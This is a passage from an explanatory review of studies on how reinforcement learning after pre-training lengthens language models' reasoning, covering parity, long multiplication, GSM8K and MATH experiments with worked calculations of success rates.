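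This calculation assumes only that the model lacks the full parity as a feature. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a logistic regression given every product of bits except the product of all of them learns exactly these first-token probabilities. The value of one third depends on the mixture, however. In a variation, they added a third form of example, in which the running product skips every other step. When these made up 35% of the examples and complete chains only 10%, the model learned the task in pre-training alone and answered with medium-length chains.

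With few enough bits, pre-training alone also succeeds eventually, even when only a minority of the examples are long. At 11 and 12 bits, some runs finally learned to give the parity directly, in one token. The group compared how many examples were needed with and without reinforcement learning as the number of bits rose from 6 to 12, and the advantage of adding reinforcement learning seemed to grow exponentially. They tried only a dozen points for switching from pre-training to reinforcement learning. At 12 bits, only one of three pre-training runs succeeded, and they left the other two out of the comparison, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

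### Ten million examples, then a handful of updates

After 20,000 iterations, when the $p=0.25$ model's greedy accuracy was still at chance, the group switched its training to GRPO. The reward was 1 if the last token before the stop marker equalled the parity and 0 otherwise, regardless of the response's length or whether its steps were correct. Each update used 64 sampled attempts.

Within a handful of reinforcement learning updates, greedy accuracy rose from about 50% to 100%, and answers grew from 1 token to 50. Twenty updates use 1,280 attempts. When training instead continued with next-token prediction, past ten million examples, the greedy answer was still one token long and no more accurate than chance.

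The model was rewarded often, but it seldom used the method that always works, which is to write a long answer. An attempt by the $p=0.25$ model succeeds 62.5% of the time, so a group of four contains both right and wrong attempts about 83% of the time. Against a baseline of 0.625, a long answer has an advantage of +0.375. A short answer has +0.375 when lucky and −0.625 when unlucky, for an average of −0.125. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a full solution, so a single reward is a poor guide to which method is better, but over a few dozen attempts long answers get more reward on average. Training therefore favours the more accurate style, as in *Echo Chamber*, with the success rates here fixed at 1 for long answers and ½ for short ones.

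The result held under many changes to the setup. The group tried networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers, different widths, and a second architecture, Mistral, which was less stable in pre-training. Pre-training alone did not produce a consistently accurate model in any of these configurations. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE or STaR gave similar results, as did most changes to the sampling temperature.

STaR became unstable with a high sampling temperature and a reward for the final token only. At a high temperature, more of the long answers contain a mistake. Because there are only two possible final tokens, many of these answers still end correctly. STaR then fine-tunes on them, mistakes included, and has no penalty for wrong answers to counteract this. STaR did not have this problem when the reward checked every step.

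Starting too early also caused trouble. Tsilivis and colleagues began GRPO from checkpoints at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 iterations, and report that after too early a start the answers may grow longer without the model learning the task. Their analysis of noisy data suggests why a half-learned chain is worth so little. Suppose each of the 50 steps multiplies wrongly with probability $\eta$, independently of the others. Two errors cancel, so the final token is right whenever the number of errors is even, and that has probability

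$$\frac{1+(1-2\eta)^{50}}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the final answer is right 95% of the time. At 1% it is right 68% of the time, and at 5% only 50.3%, which is barely better than guessing. The paper doesn't explain why answers still grew longer in the early runs. Long answers may have been right slightly more often than guesses, enough for the reward to favour them, while a single reward for the final answer may have given little information about which step had failed.

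The number of worked examples seen before the switch probably matters more than their share. At $p=0.1$, every algorithm succeeded at most temperatures when started from 20,000 iterations, by which point the model had seen about 512,000 worked examples. At $p=0.05$, starting from 20,000 iterations (about 256,000 worked examples) was unreliable with every algorithm, and starting from 50,000 (about 640,000) worked more often.

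More pre-training can't help if the model can't learn the steps from the data. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a related task, a chain of many three-bit parities, in which a model given supervised fine-tuning on too few examples doesn't learn the individual parities. Reinforcement learning then also fails, because the chance of producing a whole valid chain is exponentially small. In the 50-bit task, a guess is still right half the time, but the reward can make a working chain more common only if the model already produces one sometimes.

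Training can succeed even when the examples contain mistakes. When researchers corrupted each step of the training chains with 10% probability, the model's answers seemed unrelated to the parity after pre-training, but some combinations of algorithm and temperature still produced a model that solved the task. The paper doesn't explain why. The correct token may have remained the most likely one at every step, so that the model had learned the rule but sampling hid it.

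### Each round doubles the odds of a long answer

The speed of the change is easiest to calculate for STaR, which trains only on correct attempts, when the reward checks the whole answer. An answer passes this check if it gives either the complete running product or only the correct parity.

Start from a model that writes a long, correct answer with probability $p$ and a short one with probability $1-p$. Half of the short ones are wrong and drop out. Among the answers that remain, the share of long ones is

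$$p_{\text{next}}=\frac{p}{p+\frac{1-p}{2}}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The model now trains on this new mixture with the next-token loss. Because it is calibrated, the share in its own outputs comes to match the new share in the mixture. The short answers in the mixture are all correct, but they are no easier to learn from than those in pre-training, so the model's own short answers are still right half the time. The next round starts the same way, but with a larger $p$.

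In terms of odds the rule is simpler still. Since $1-p_{\text{next}}=(1-p)/(1+p)$,

$$\frac{p_{\text{next}}}{1-p_{\text{next}}}=2\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The filter keeps all the long answers and half the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double. The factor is two because the task has two possible answers. If guesses succeeded one time in ten, the filter would multiply the odds by ten.

At $p=0.05$ the odds start at 1 to 19. These are the calculated values for the following rounds:

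| STaR rounds completed | Odds of long to short | Share of long answers | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 19 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 to 19 | 29.6% | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 to 19 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 100% |

Sampled accuracy rises by a few points every round. Greedy accuracy stays at chance for three rounds, then jumps to perfect when the share of long answers passes one third and sampled accuracy passes two thirds. The underlying probabilities change smoothly, and the jump comes from always taking the most likely token. Anyone who followed only the greedy score would think the model had suddenly gained a new ability.

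Even when long answers start out rare, this stage takes few rounds. After $n$ rounds the odds of a long answer are $2^n p/(1-p)$, and greedy decoding switches to long answers when the odds exceed 1 to 2, so the switch takes about $\log_2\frac{1-p}{2p}$ rounds. That is one round for a share $p$ of 25%, nine for one in a thousand, and nineteen for one in a million. The calculation assumes that the model has learned the long form perfectly and that each round contains enough long answers to learn from. With the 3,200 samples per round that the group used, a share of one in a million would usually yield no long answers.

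GRPO and REINFORCE don't follow this recursion exactly, because they take small steps and never refit the model to a filtered set. Tsilivis and colleagues note that they could analyse a version of REINFORCE in nearly the same way, since its loss is also next-token prediction with different weights on the two forms.

### What the group proved

The proofs replace the transformer with a much simpler model, a series of linear classifiers. One uses the input bits to choose the first token, and another decides whether to stop after it. Each remaining classifier chooses one later token. Its inputs include the product of the latest token with every input bit, so the correct next step is always among them. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (small steps on one random example at a time) with a penalty on large weights.

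The first theorem concerns pre-training. Take any number of bits $d\ge 2$, any share $p$ between 0 and 3/4, and a small enough error $\varepsilon$. After a number of steps polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/p$, the model $\pi$ satisfies, with high probability and for every input $x$,

$$\big|\pi(\text{full chain}\mid x)-p\big|\lesssim\varepsilon,\qquad \Big|\pi(\text{short and correct}\mid x)-\tfrac{1-p}{2}\Big|\lesssim\varepsilon,$$

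where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Its greedy answer is

$$
\text{greedy}(x)=
\begin{cases}
x_1,\ \text{stop} & \text{if } p<1/3,\\
x_1,\ x_1x_2,\ \dots,\ x_1\cdots x_d,\ \text{stop} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

According to the theorem, the model copies the proportions in its data, and greedy decoding scores at chance below the threshold and perfectly above it. The permitted error shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1/3, so the theorem requires more and more training there. The authors connect this with the trouble they had training transformers near the threshold.

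The second theorem continues from that model with $p<1/3$ and applies STaR with the reward that checks the whole chain. It requires pre-training to be accurate to within a small multiple of $p/(1-p)$, since errors in the share can double each round along with the odds. Each round again takes a polynomial number of steps. Let $p_0=p$ and $p_{n+1}=2p_n/(1+p_n)$. Then there is a number of rounds

$$n^\star=O\!\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)$$

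such that, with high probability, the chance of a full chain after $n\le n^\star$ rounds stays close to $p_n$, with an error of order $2^n\varepsilon$. After $n^\star$ rounds, greedy decoding gives the full, correct chain for every input. If $p$ shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/d$, the total number of training steps is polynomial in $d$.

Long examples must not be exponentially rare because the model has to see some during pre-training. If their share were $2^{-50}$, reinforcement learning would in principle need only about 49 doublings. But 12.8 million pre-training examples would almost certainly include no long ones, so there would be no initial share for reinforcement learning to double.

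The theorems explain the transformers least well on why the short form fails. In the proof, the classifier that picks the first token is linear in the bits, so it can't express the product of even two of them, which makes the short form impossible. A shallow transformer can express the parity of any number of bits, as the authors stress, but fails to learn it. The threshold argument applies to both cases because it requires only that the parity feature be absent, whatever the reason.

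The rates are also very loose. The formal version allows the number of steps for some positions to grow as $d^9$, before counting the dependence on $\varepsilon$. For 50 bits that is about 2 quadrillion steps, more than the number of possible inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues call their step counts for the reinforcement learning rounds very pessimistic, partly because the proof restarts the model from zero each round. The theorems describe how the amount of training grows with the number of bits, but the experiments are a better guide to how much 50 bits required.

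The theorem requires a reward that checks every step, but most of the experiments succeeded with one that checked only the final token. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that an outcome reward can be enough for a one-layer linear transformer on a different task, finding a path through a graph, as long as the training problems include enough easy ones.

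The paper describes its theorems as the first to separate next-token prediction from next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning in models that write one token at a time. The separation concerns greedy decoding. The pre-trained model already contains the solution, and other methods could extract it. Each sampled answer is right with probability $(1+p)/2$ for every input, so the majority of many samples is almost always right. At $p=0.25$, a vote among 101 samples would be correct more than 99% of the time without any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes the good method the default, so one answer is enough.

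### Longer answers without a need for more computation

The usual explanation for long reasoning is that hard problems need it. A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token, and some problems need more sequential steps than that. Writing out intermediate results lets the model use its own output as input for further steps. Theoretical work that Tsilivis and colleagues cite shows that, with a chain of polynomial length, a transformer can simulate any circuit of polynomial size. On this view, answers get longer during reinforcement learning because the task requires the extra computation.

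Parity is a useful test because a small transformer can compute it without intermediate steps, by averaging the bits and passing the result through a small network. In the runs at 11 and 12 bits, the model did learn to answer in a single token. At 50 bits, the answers still grew to full length. The model had learned to compute parity step by step but not directly, so reinforcement learning favored the long answers.

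Nor does the growth come from GRPO's division by answer length, since REINFORCE and STaR produced the same growth without it.

An experiment with 15 bits shows that the length at which answers settle depends on what the model has learned so far. The data contained 10% full chains, 10% chains that skipped every other step, and 80% short answers. Training then continued with REINFORCE from a late checkpoint that had learned both kinds of chain. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.4 times the answer's length divided by 15. Not counting the stop marker, a guess gets an average reward of about 0.47, a correct full chain of 15 tokens gets 0.60, and a correct medium chain of 8 tokens gets about 0.79. The trained model was accurate and its answers were shorter. Without the length penalty, the same checkpoint also reached 100% accuracy but kept writing a mixture of medium and long chains.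 Once a model can do a task in fewer steps, extra length does not improve accuracy, but a reward for correctness alone does not push the model to shorten its answers.

Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the growth in answer length during reinforcement learning is a learning phenomenon in its own right. They don't reject the computational view, since a model can only learn what it can represent, and on many tasks both explanations will predict longer answers. They saw similar growth in models trained on multiplication and on school mathematics, where the extra steps may well be needed for the computation too.

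The parity experiment can't fully explain why R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer over thousands of steps, with no visible limit. With parity, answers reach 50 tokens almost at once and stop there because the training data contain nothing longer. A shift towards a long format that the base model could already produce might explain the start of R1-Zero's growth, but probably not all of it.

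## Multiplying long numbers and solving school mathematics

A small transformer can in principle compute parity in one step, so the parity experiments left open whether the same training works when a model needs the intermediate steps. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on multiplication and school mathematics. In long multiplication, each running total depends on the one before. They cite a report that even GPT-4 struggled to multiply four-digit numbers accurately without a calculator.

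### Worked products and bare ones

They trained a GPT-2 model with about 124 million parameters from scratch on pairs of numbers with 4, 5 or 7 digits each. Every example gave the two numbers and their product. Long examples also wrote out the usual school method. For 2365 × 4347 it goes like this:

| Step | Partial product | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2365 × 7 | 16,555 | 16,555 |
| 2365 × 40 | 94,600 | 111,155 |
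| 2365 × 300 | 709,500 | 820,655 |
| 2365 × 4000 | 9,460,000 | 10,280,655 |

A short example skipped all of this and gave a marker followed by 10,280,655. Both formats wrote every number backwards, units first, because earlier work had found that this order helps such transformers with arithmetic. With four-digit numbers, a long answer took 59 tokens and a short one took 13. With seven-digit numbers, they took 167 and 19.

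Each size had its own training set of 808,000 different examples, and the share of worked examples, $p$, was 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%. A 10% share was about 80,800 worked examples. The model went through the four-digit set 15 times and the others 50 times. Even the four-digit set covered only about 1% of all possible pairs, and the tests used 1,000 pairs that were not in it, so the model could not rely on memorized products.

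### Zero accuracy from a model that can multiply

When every example was worked, the models quickly learned to multiply. When the share was small, greedy accuracy stayed close to 0% throughout pre-training. In some of these runs, however, accuracy under sampling suddenly jumped to about $p$. The model had learned the long form and produced it as often as the data did, as in the parity task. A blind guess at a product of $2n$ digits is right with probability $10^{-2n}$, so sampled accuracy is

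$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 10^{-2n}\approx p.$$

For five-digit numbers, a random guess is right about once in ten billion tries. A trained model probably does better, since the first and last digits of a product are fairly easy to predict, but not by enough to matter. At a 25% share, about a quarter of the samples are correct multiplications worked out in full, while the greedy answer is always a guess with no working and is almost always wrong.

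Greedy decoding became unstable when the share was near one half, but on parity the switch came at one third. The formats can explain the difference. In parity, half of the short answers begin with the same token as a long one. In multiplication, a short answer always begins with the marker and a long one with a digit, so the first token decides the format, and greedy decoding picks whichever format is more common.

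The researchers then switched to GRPO, with groups of four attempts and a reward of 1 only if the whole product was right. With five-digit numbers and a 25% share, greedy accuracy rose rapidly from about 0% to about 100%, and the answers grew to the length of the worked examples. This stage took about 3.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 21 to 38 hours for pre-training.

Tsilivis and colleagues say this capability seems almost absent during pre-training. That is true if it is measured by greedy accuracy, but sampling the model would have revealed it. Pass@k, which is useless on parity because guesses succeed so often, works well here. At a 25% success rate, ten samples include a correct product 94% of the time, while ten blind guesses almost never do.

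The reward also separates worked answers from guesses much better in multiplication than in parity, where half of all guesses earned it. Almost every rewarded multiplication attempt works through the steps. Filtering out the failures doubled the odds of a long answer in parity, but in multiplication a single round of filtering would leave almost only long answers. However, more groups contain no successful attempt. With four attempts per group, this happens 32% of the time when the success rate is 25%, and 66% of the time when it is 10%. Those groups produce no update, but the remaining groups are enough for the model to learn.

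### Seven digits and a 10% share

The hardest combination was seven-digit numbers with worked solutions in only 10% of the examples. None of the three runs, which differed only in their random seed, learned the long form, in which the working is written out, even after 38 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning then failed because it had no correct long solutions to reinforce. A model that could only guess, with a one in $10^{14}$ chance of being right, would need about 100 trillion attempts to earn one reward.

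Before reinforcement learning began, these runs and the five-digit runs that later succeeded all had greedy accuracy of about zero. They differed in whether the models already produced correct worked answers when sampled.

The length of the answers probably made the seven-digit task harder. A wrong digit early in the working usually makes the product wrong, so nearly every token has to be right. If each token is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 59-token answer is entirely right 55% of the time and a 167-token answer 19% of the time. At 95% per token, these rates fall to about 5% and 0.02%. A model that has almost learned the method can therefore still earn no reward.

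It is less clear whether the low share itself caused the failure. The training set always had 808,000 examples, so a 10% share also meant only 80,800 different worked solutions, compared with 202,000 at 25%. In the parity runs, the number of worked examples seemed to matter more than their share, so a larger seven-digit set with the same 10% share might have worked.

Even on the four-digit task, reinforcement learning didn't help when it started too early in pre-training, though at every share it succeeded from at least one checkpoint. Some early checkpoints at a 50% share only appeared to fail. After reinforcement learning, these models gave the right product but kept writing until they reached the length limit. The reward function accepted these answers, but the test program marked them wrong.

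A software setting caused another false failure. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during pre-training to reduce overfitting. The reinforcement learning library left such random effects on while it sampled attempts, and the model produced no correct answers, even in the first iteration. With answers this long, a little extra randomness at each token can reduce a good success rate to zero. Training worked once the group turned these effects off.

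### Testing a checkpoint before training

The group says reinforcement learning helps "provided the pretraining checkpoint has developed some correlation with the target". They don't define this exactly, but in context it means that the model's sampled answers are right more often than guesses would be.

A developer can check this with little compute before training. They can sample answers to problems the model hasn't seen, using the same software and temperature as the training run, then score the answers with the same reward function and compare the result with the rate for guessing. Using the same software would have exposed the dropout problem.

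For multiplication, 1,000 samples are enough. A model with a 10% success rate will get about 100 right, and if a model gets none right, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. Parity is harder to test because guessing is right 50% of the time. If 10% of answers are long, the expected accuracy is 55%, which is about three standard errors above guessing with 1,000 samples. If 5% are long, the gap is half as large, and a reliable test takes several thousand samples. Scoring long and short answers separately makes the difference obvious, since the long ones should be right almost every time.

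A checkpoint that fails this test may still be trainable, as some of the parity models with corrupted examples were. With 25 bits and a 25% share, their expected accuracy was 50.05%, and telling that apart from 50% would take several million samples. A lower sampling temperature might have revealed the ability. If the model had learned the right rule along with the examples' 10% error rate per step, halving the temperature would cut the error rate to about 1.2% per step, and about 77% of the long answers would be right. Testing at more than one temperature therefore makes sense before giving up on a checkpoint.

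### Fewer than 200 worked solutions

The multiplication models were trained only on multiplication. The group next used Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pre-trained on data that almost certainly included a good deal of worked mathematics. They split the GSM8K word problems in half, fine-tuned the model on the first half, and ran GRPO on the second.

Each fine-tuning example had a reasoning section followed by an answer section, and in the short examples the reasoning section was empty. In the main experiment, only 5% of the examples kept their reasoning. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so this is fewer than 200 worked solutions. The baseline was the best of the models fine-tuned with the reasoning left in every example.

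After one pass through the 5% data, the model's accuracy was low and its answers were much shorter than the baseline's. Both increased over the rest of the 30 passes, but accuracy levelled off below the baseline. Reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy to the baseline and lengthened the answers, even when it started from the checkpoint after the first pass. Accuracy here is averaged over four sampled answers per question, so the rise means the model gave correct answers more often. It can't be a side effect of greedy decoding, as the sudden jump on parity was.

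The reward was 100 points for a correct answer in the right place, 20 for a correct answer elsewhere, and 5 for each of the two sections that was properly marked. Tsilivis and colleagues print a group of 32 attempts the model made at a problem about ages at the first training step. Only one attempt gave the correct answer. That attempt's reasoning section read "could not solve the problem", so the answer was presumably a lucky guess. The only attempt with lengthy working got the answer wrong and left out the section marks, so it scored 0.

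The average reward in that group was 12.3 points. Before scaling, the lucky guess had an advantage of +87.7, an ordinary wrong guess −2.3, and the long attempt −12.3. On its own, this group would have made the model less likely to write out its reasoning.

By step 58 the model was writing longer answers, but the rewards for them were still erratic. In one attempt at a problem about marking exams, it correctly worked out that the teacher marked 36 papers on Tuesday, then gave 36 as its answer instead of the 12 that remained. In another, it reached 12 through muddled arithmetic and received the full reward. Around step 117, nearly all the attempts at a printed problem were fully worked and correct. Over many groups, worked solutions evidently earned higher rewards often enough to outweigh the lucky guesses.

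Changing the share of worked solutions changed how reliably this happened:

- At 0%, reinforcement learning succeeded from only two of seven checkpoints, and in those two cases the answers did not get longer.
- At 1%, or about 40 worked solutions, accuracy and length rose from almost every checkpoint. In the two runs where length did not grow, accuracy levelled off at a low value.
- At larger shares it succeeded consistently, and runs from different checkpoints ended with similar accuracy and length.

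Llama had very probably learned to write worked solutions in pre-training, but in the 0% runs, fine-tuning on bare answers taught it to leave the reasoning section empty. Reinforcement learning did not bring the reasoning back in five of the seven checkpoints. Fine-tuning can apparently make a model use an existing ability too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward it. A few dozen worked examples were usually enough to prevent this.

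### Gains beyond the training examples

After the 5% model reached the baseline, its accuracy kept improving and its answers kept getting longer. By step 4,676, it was starting its answers by listing the facts in the question line by line, then writing out every sum, in a much wordier style than the GSM8K solutions. The group suggests that the model "mines" the fine-tuning examples in the first, steep phase of the run and draws on something from pre-training in the later phase.

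This is plausible, since the later style did not come from the fine-tuning data. It also resembles the long, slow growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which the parity model could not reproduce. But the evidence comes mostly from reading printed answers, and no run compared models with different pre-training. GRPO's division by answer length could also explain some of the extra length, though not, by itself, the higher accuracy.

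### Competition problems the models may already have studied

For the harder MATH problems, the group used 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The pattern was similar. Fine-tuning with few worked solutions gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning with all of them, and the checkpoints with the smallest shares of worked solutions gained the most from reinforcement learning relative to where they started. Their answers also grew longer. The runs eventually collapsed, which the group attributes to a high learning rate, and the published curves stop before that point.

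The printed answers from a run of the 3-billion-parameter model with a 1% share show the model finding the long format. At the first step it gave short, wrong answers. At step 87 it was putting bits of arithmetic in the answer section, with little success. At step 92 it answered 1 in 18 of 20 attempts at a logarithm problem, almost always without any working. In one attempt it worked through the problem and got the correct answer, 2, earning the full 100 points. Ten steps later it was writing long solutions like those in the fine-tuning data, and several were correct. The printed answers at each step are for a different problem, so they illustrate the change but don't measure it.

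The 8-billion-parameter model, also with a 1% share, started in a worse position. At the first training step, all 20 of its attempts at a geometry problem were wrong. Nineteen earned 10 points for their format, and one earned 5 because of a formatting slip. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the attempt with the slip had an advantage of −4.36, as large as the +4.36 that a lone correct answer would have received. The group therefore produced an update, but only about formatting. By step 181 the model was writing longer answers that ignored the format of the fine-tuning examples, so it probably had not learned to write them from those examples.

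Tsilivis and colleagues believe that Meta trained both models heavily on MATH before releasing them. If so, reinforcement learning may have brought back solutions or habits from that earlier training, and a 1% share is weak evidence of how few worked examples a model needs.

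## Starting reinforcement learning at different points of pre-training

Nobody outside Meta knows how many worked solutions Llama had been trained on before Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned it, so their school-mathematics runs can't show how much pre-training a model needs before reinforcement learning works. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pre-trained their own model to find out. It has 1 billion parameters and the OLMo 2 architecture, and was pre-trained on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics. By a common rule of thumb, the efficient amount of training for a model this size is about 20 billion tokens.

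The group saved checkpoints during pre-training and trained them in three ways: with reinforcement learning directly, with SFT on worked solutions, and with SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions, the usual order. The questions came from OpenMathInstruct, whose problems imitate either GSM8K or the harder MATH set. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with 32 attempts per problem. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1.

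### From 2% to 18% after 4 billion tokens

After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt. Direct reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. The comparison favours the base model, if anything, because its prompt included eight worked examples and the trained model's prompt had none.

A 2% success rate may be enough for reinforcement learning to get started when the model makes 32 attempts per problem. If every problem had that rate, 48% of these groups of 32 would contain at least one success. The real figure was probably lower, since problems vary in difficulty and the model does worse without examples in its prompt.

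When SFT used one worked solution per problem, direct training from the 10-billion-token checkpoint onwards beat SFT on single attempts and matched the usual pipeline, even though the directly trained model saw no worked solutions after pre-training. OpenMathInstruct has about 23 solutions per problem. When SFT used all of them, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy, and SFT alone gave the best pass@8 and pass@32. Reinforcement learning could therefore make up for a small supply of worked solutions, but could not fully replace a large and varied one.

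Starting reinforcement learning early doesn't necessarily save compute. Ten passes over 80,000 problems with 32 attempts at each come to 25.6 million attempts. At an assumed 200 tokens per attempt, the model would generate about 5 billion tokens, more than the earliest of these checkpoints had been trained on. Bansal and colleagues were studying what each method achieves with enough compute, so their result doesn't show that a developer should stop pre-training at 4 billion tokens.

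### Good rewards in training, no progress on the test

For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs improved a great deal, while others from the same checkpoint with the same settings barely improved. The companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the group ran four seeds on the early checkpoints and reported the best. The 18% is therefore the best of four runs, and the average was presumably lower.

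At 4 billion tokens, a successful seed and a failed seed had almost identical training rewards. On held-out problems, however, the failed seed's reward reached only 0.1, the reward for correct formatting alone. Its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K hardly moved, and its pass@32 fell.

This differs from the seven-digit multiplication runs, which failed because they had no successes to reward. Here the model did earn rewards, but what it learned didn't carry over to new problems. According to the blog post, it may have learned superficial patterns. It may instead have memorized answers, since each run went over the same problems up to ten times. The parity runs that started too early also produced longer answers without learning the task, so rising reward or longer answers are weak evidence of progress when training starts from an immature checkpoint. Tracking accuracy on held-out problems would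 have revealed the bad seed partway through the run.

### Ten billion tokens of mathematics against a fourfold larger model

On the harder MATH problems, direct training raised pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5 to 10 percentage points, but it never caught up with SFT or the usual pipeline. More pre-training on the same mixture didn't close the gap, so the group tried two other changes.

The first change was to use a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, pre-trained on the same 50 billion tokens. It was more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter model both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. The second change kept the small model and mixed another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, into its pre-training data. The gain from reinforcement learning was then substantially larger, and direct training matched SFT on MATH.

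Adding the data took about 20% more pre-training compute, while the larger model took about four times as much. This is a good argument for adding data, with two reservations. The larger model was trained on 12.5 tokens per parameter, fewer than the rule of thumb recommends. The added data also included over a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model was trained on the kind of answer that reinforcement learning would later reward. The result fits the earlier finding that Llama gained more from reinforcement learning after extra pre-training on mathematical web pages.

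Sampling more attempts per problem makes a rare success more likely to appear. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average, a group of 5 attempts contains a success 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 63% of the time. Bansal and colleagues tested both group sizes on an OLMo 2 model, using one set of easier problems and one set that the model had solved at most 8 times in 64. Both group sizes led to about the same final accuracy. The large groups needed fewer problems to get there, but the small groups generally needed less compute, especially on the hard set.

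This makes sense because the average number of attempts per success is the same for any group size. The hard set also included problems with success rates of up to 12.5%, which could get learning started. We can't infer from this experiment what would happen on a task where even 64 attempts almost never produce a success.

### Direct training expands, training after SFT sharpens

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems (expansion) or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts (sharpening). Expansion raises both pass@1 and pass@k at large k, while sharpening raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k flat or lower. Bansal and colleagues produced both effects from the same pre-training checkpoint.

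In the usual order, SFT raised pass@32 on GSM8K considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 while pass@32 fell slightly. Without SFT, reinforcement learning raised both. The paper's explanation is that SFT had already shown the model solutions to these same questions, so reinforcement learning mainly had to choose among them. When SFT was skipped, the model had to find solutions itself.

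From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct training and the usual pipeline reached similar final pass@32 scores on GSM8K. In the usual pipeline, SFT had therefore already produced most of the increase that reinforcement learning produced in direct training. "Expansion" here describes a rise from a low starting point, and doesn't mean that direct training solved problems that the usual pipeline couldn't.

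*Echo Chamber* offers some support for the group's explanation. In that paper, a small model lost a little pass@64 during reinforcement learning without any SFT, but its pre-training had included many worked solutions. The content of a model's earlier training may matter more than whether developers call that stage SFT. Bansal and colleagues used the same questions in both stages, so they can't separate the effect of having seen those particular solutions from a general narrowing caused by SFT. Their largest k was only 32, so the rise they found doesn't rule out that the model without reinforcement learning would catch up with several hundred attempts.

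SFT also lowered average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while direct reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. A combined recipe computed one update from each method at every step and averaged the two. It had the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem and preserved abilities outside mathematics, but its pass@1 was lower than that of either method alone.

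### How much exposure is enough

Knowing that a training mixture is 20% mathematics gives little information about which skills the model has practised. To control those skills more precisely, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A program generated each problem from a chosen number of arithmetic operations and a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In their tests, they counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right.

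In one experiment, pre-training used zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems with only two. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the models did not learn to solve them. At 1%, they learned, and improved even on school problems with 20 operations. They had apparently learned long calculations from the zoo problems and needed only enough school problems to learn how that setting works.

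The content of the rare examples matters as well as their share, so 1% is not a general threshold. In another experiment, the school problems in pre-training covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations, and 0.1% was enough. The models then did well on school problems even when reinforcement learning included none.

The absolute amount of data probably matters too. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, whereas Llama needed only about 40 worked solutions in fine-tuning to keep writing out its reasoning. But Llama could already reason in writing, while the small models had to learn the school setting from scratch.

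### Why gains appear at the edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. They pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts, it solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They call the range from 11 to 14 the model's edge of competence.

Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which this training had not included. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress, and the reward soon levelled off. The reward also levelled off when training used problems in the range the model had already mastered. On those easy problems, pass@1 rose under every training mixture but pass@128 did not.

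GRPO learns only from mixed groups, those containing both successes and failures, which explains much of this pattern. With six attempts per group, as in the paper's compute estimates, 97% of groups are mixed at a success rate of 50%, but only 6% are at a rate of 1% or 99%. A 1% rate, equivalent to a pass@128 of 72%, is still workable over a long run. At a rate of one in a million, a run of this size would produce about one success on average.

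Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@128 on easy problems because the model already scored close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting studies of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, since some tested familiar tasks and others unfamiliar ones. This probably explains part of the conflict, but it can't explain every result that showed no gain, because models don't score near 100% on all standard mathematics benchmarks.

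Another experiment varied the share of pre-training problems from the upper end of the 2-to-10 range. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain when these harder problems made up 20% of the data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller at 50%, but models trained on more hard problems performed better both before and after reinforcement learning. The checkpoint that gains the most therefore doesn't necessarily perform best afterward, and developers usually care about final performance.

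Many developers follow pre-training with mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower, better selection of data. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on the same range. Single-attempt accuracy within that range was highest when most of the budget went to mid-training, while accuracy on harder problems was highest when most of it went to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the harder problems once the budget was large enough.

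### When a high score marks a poor starting point

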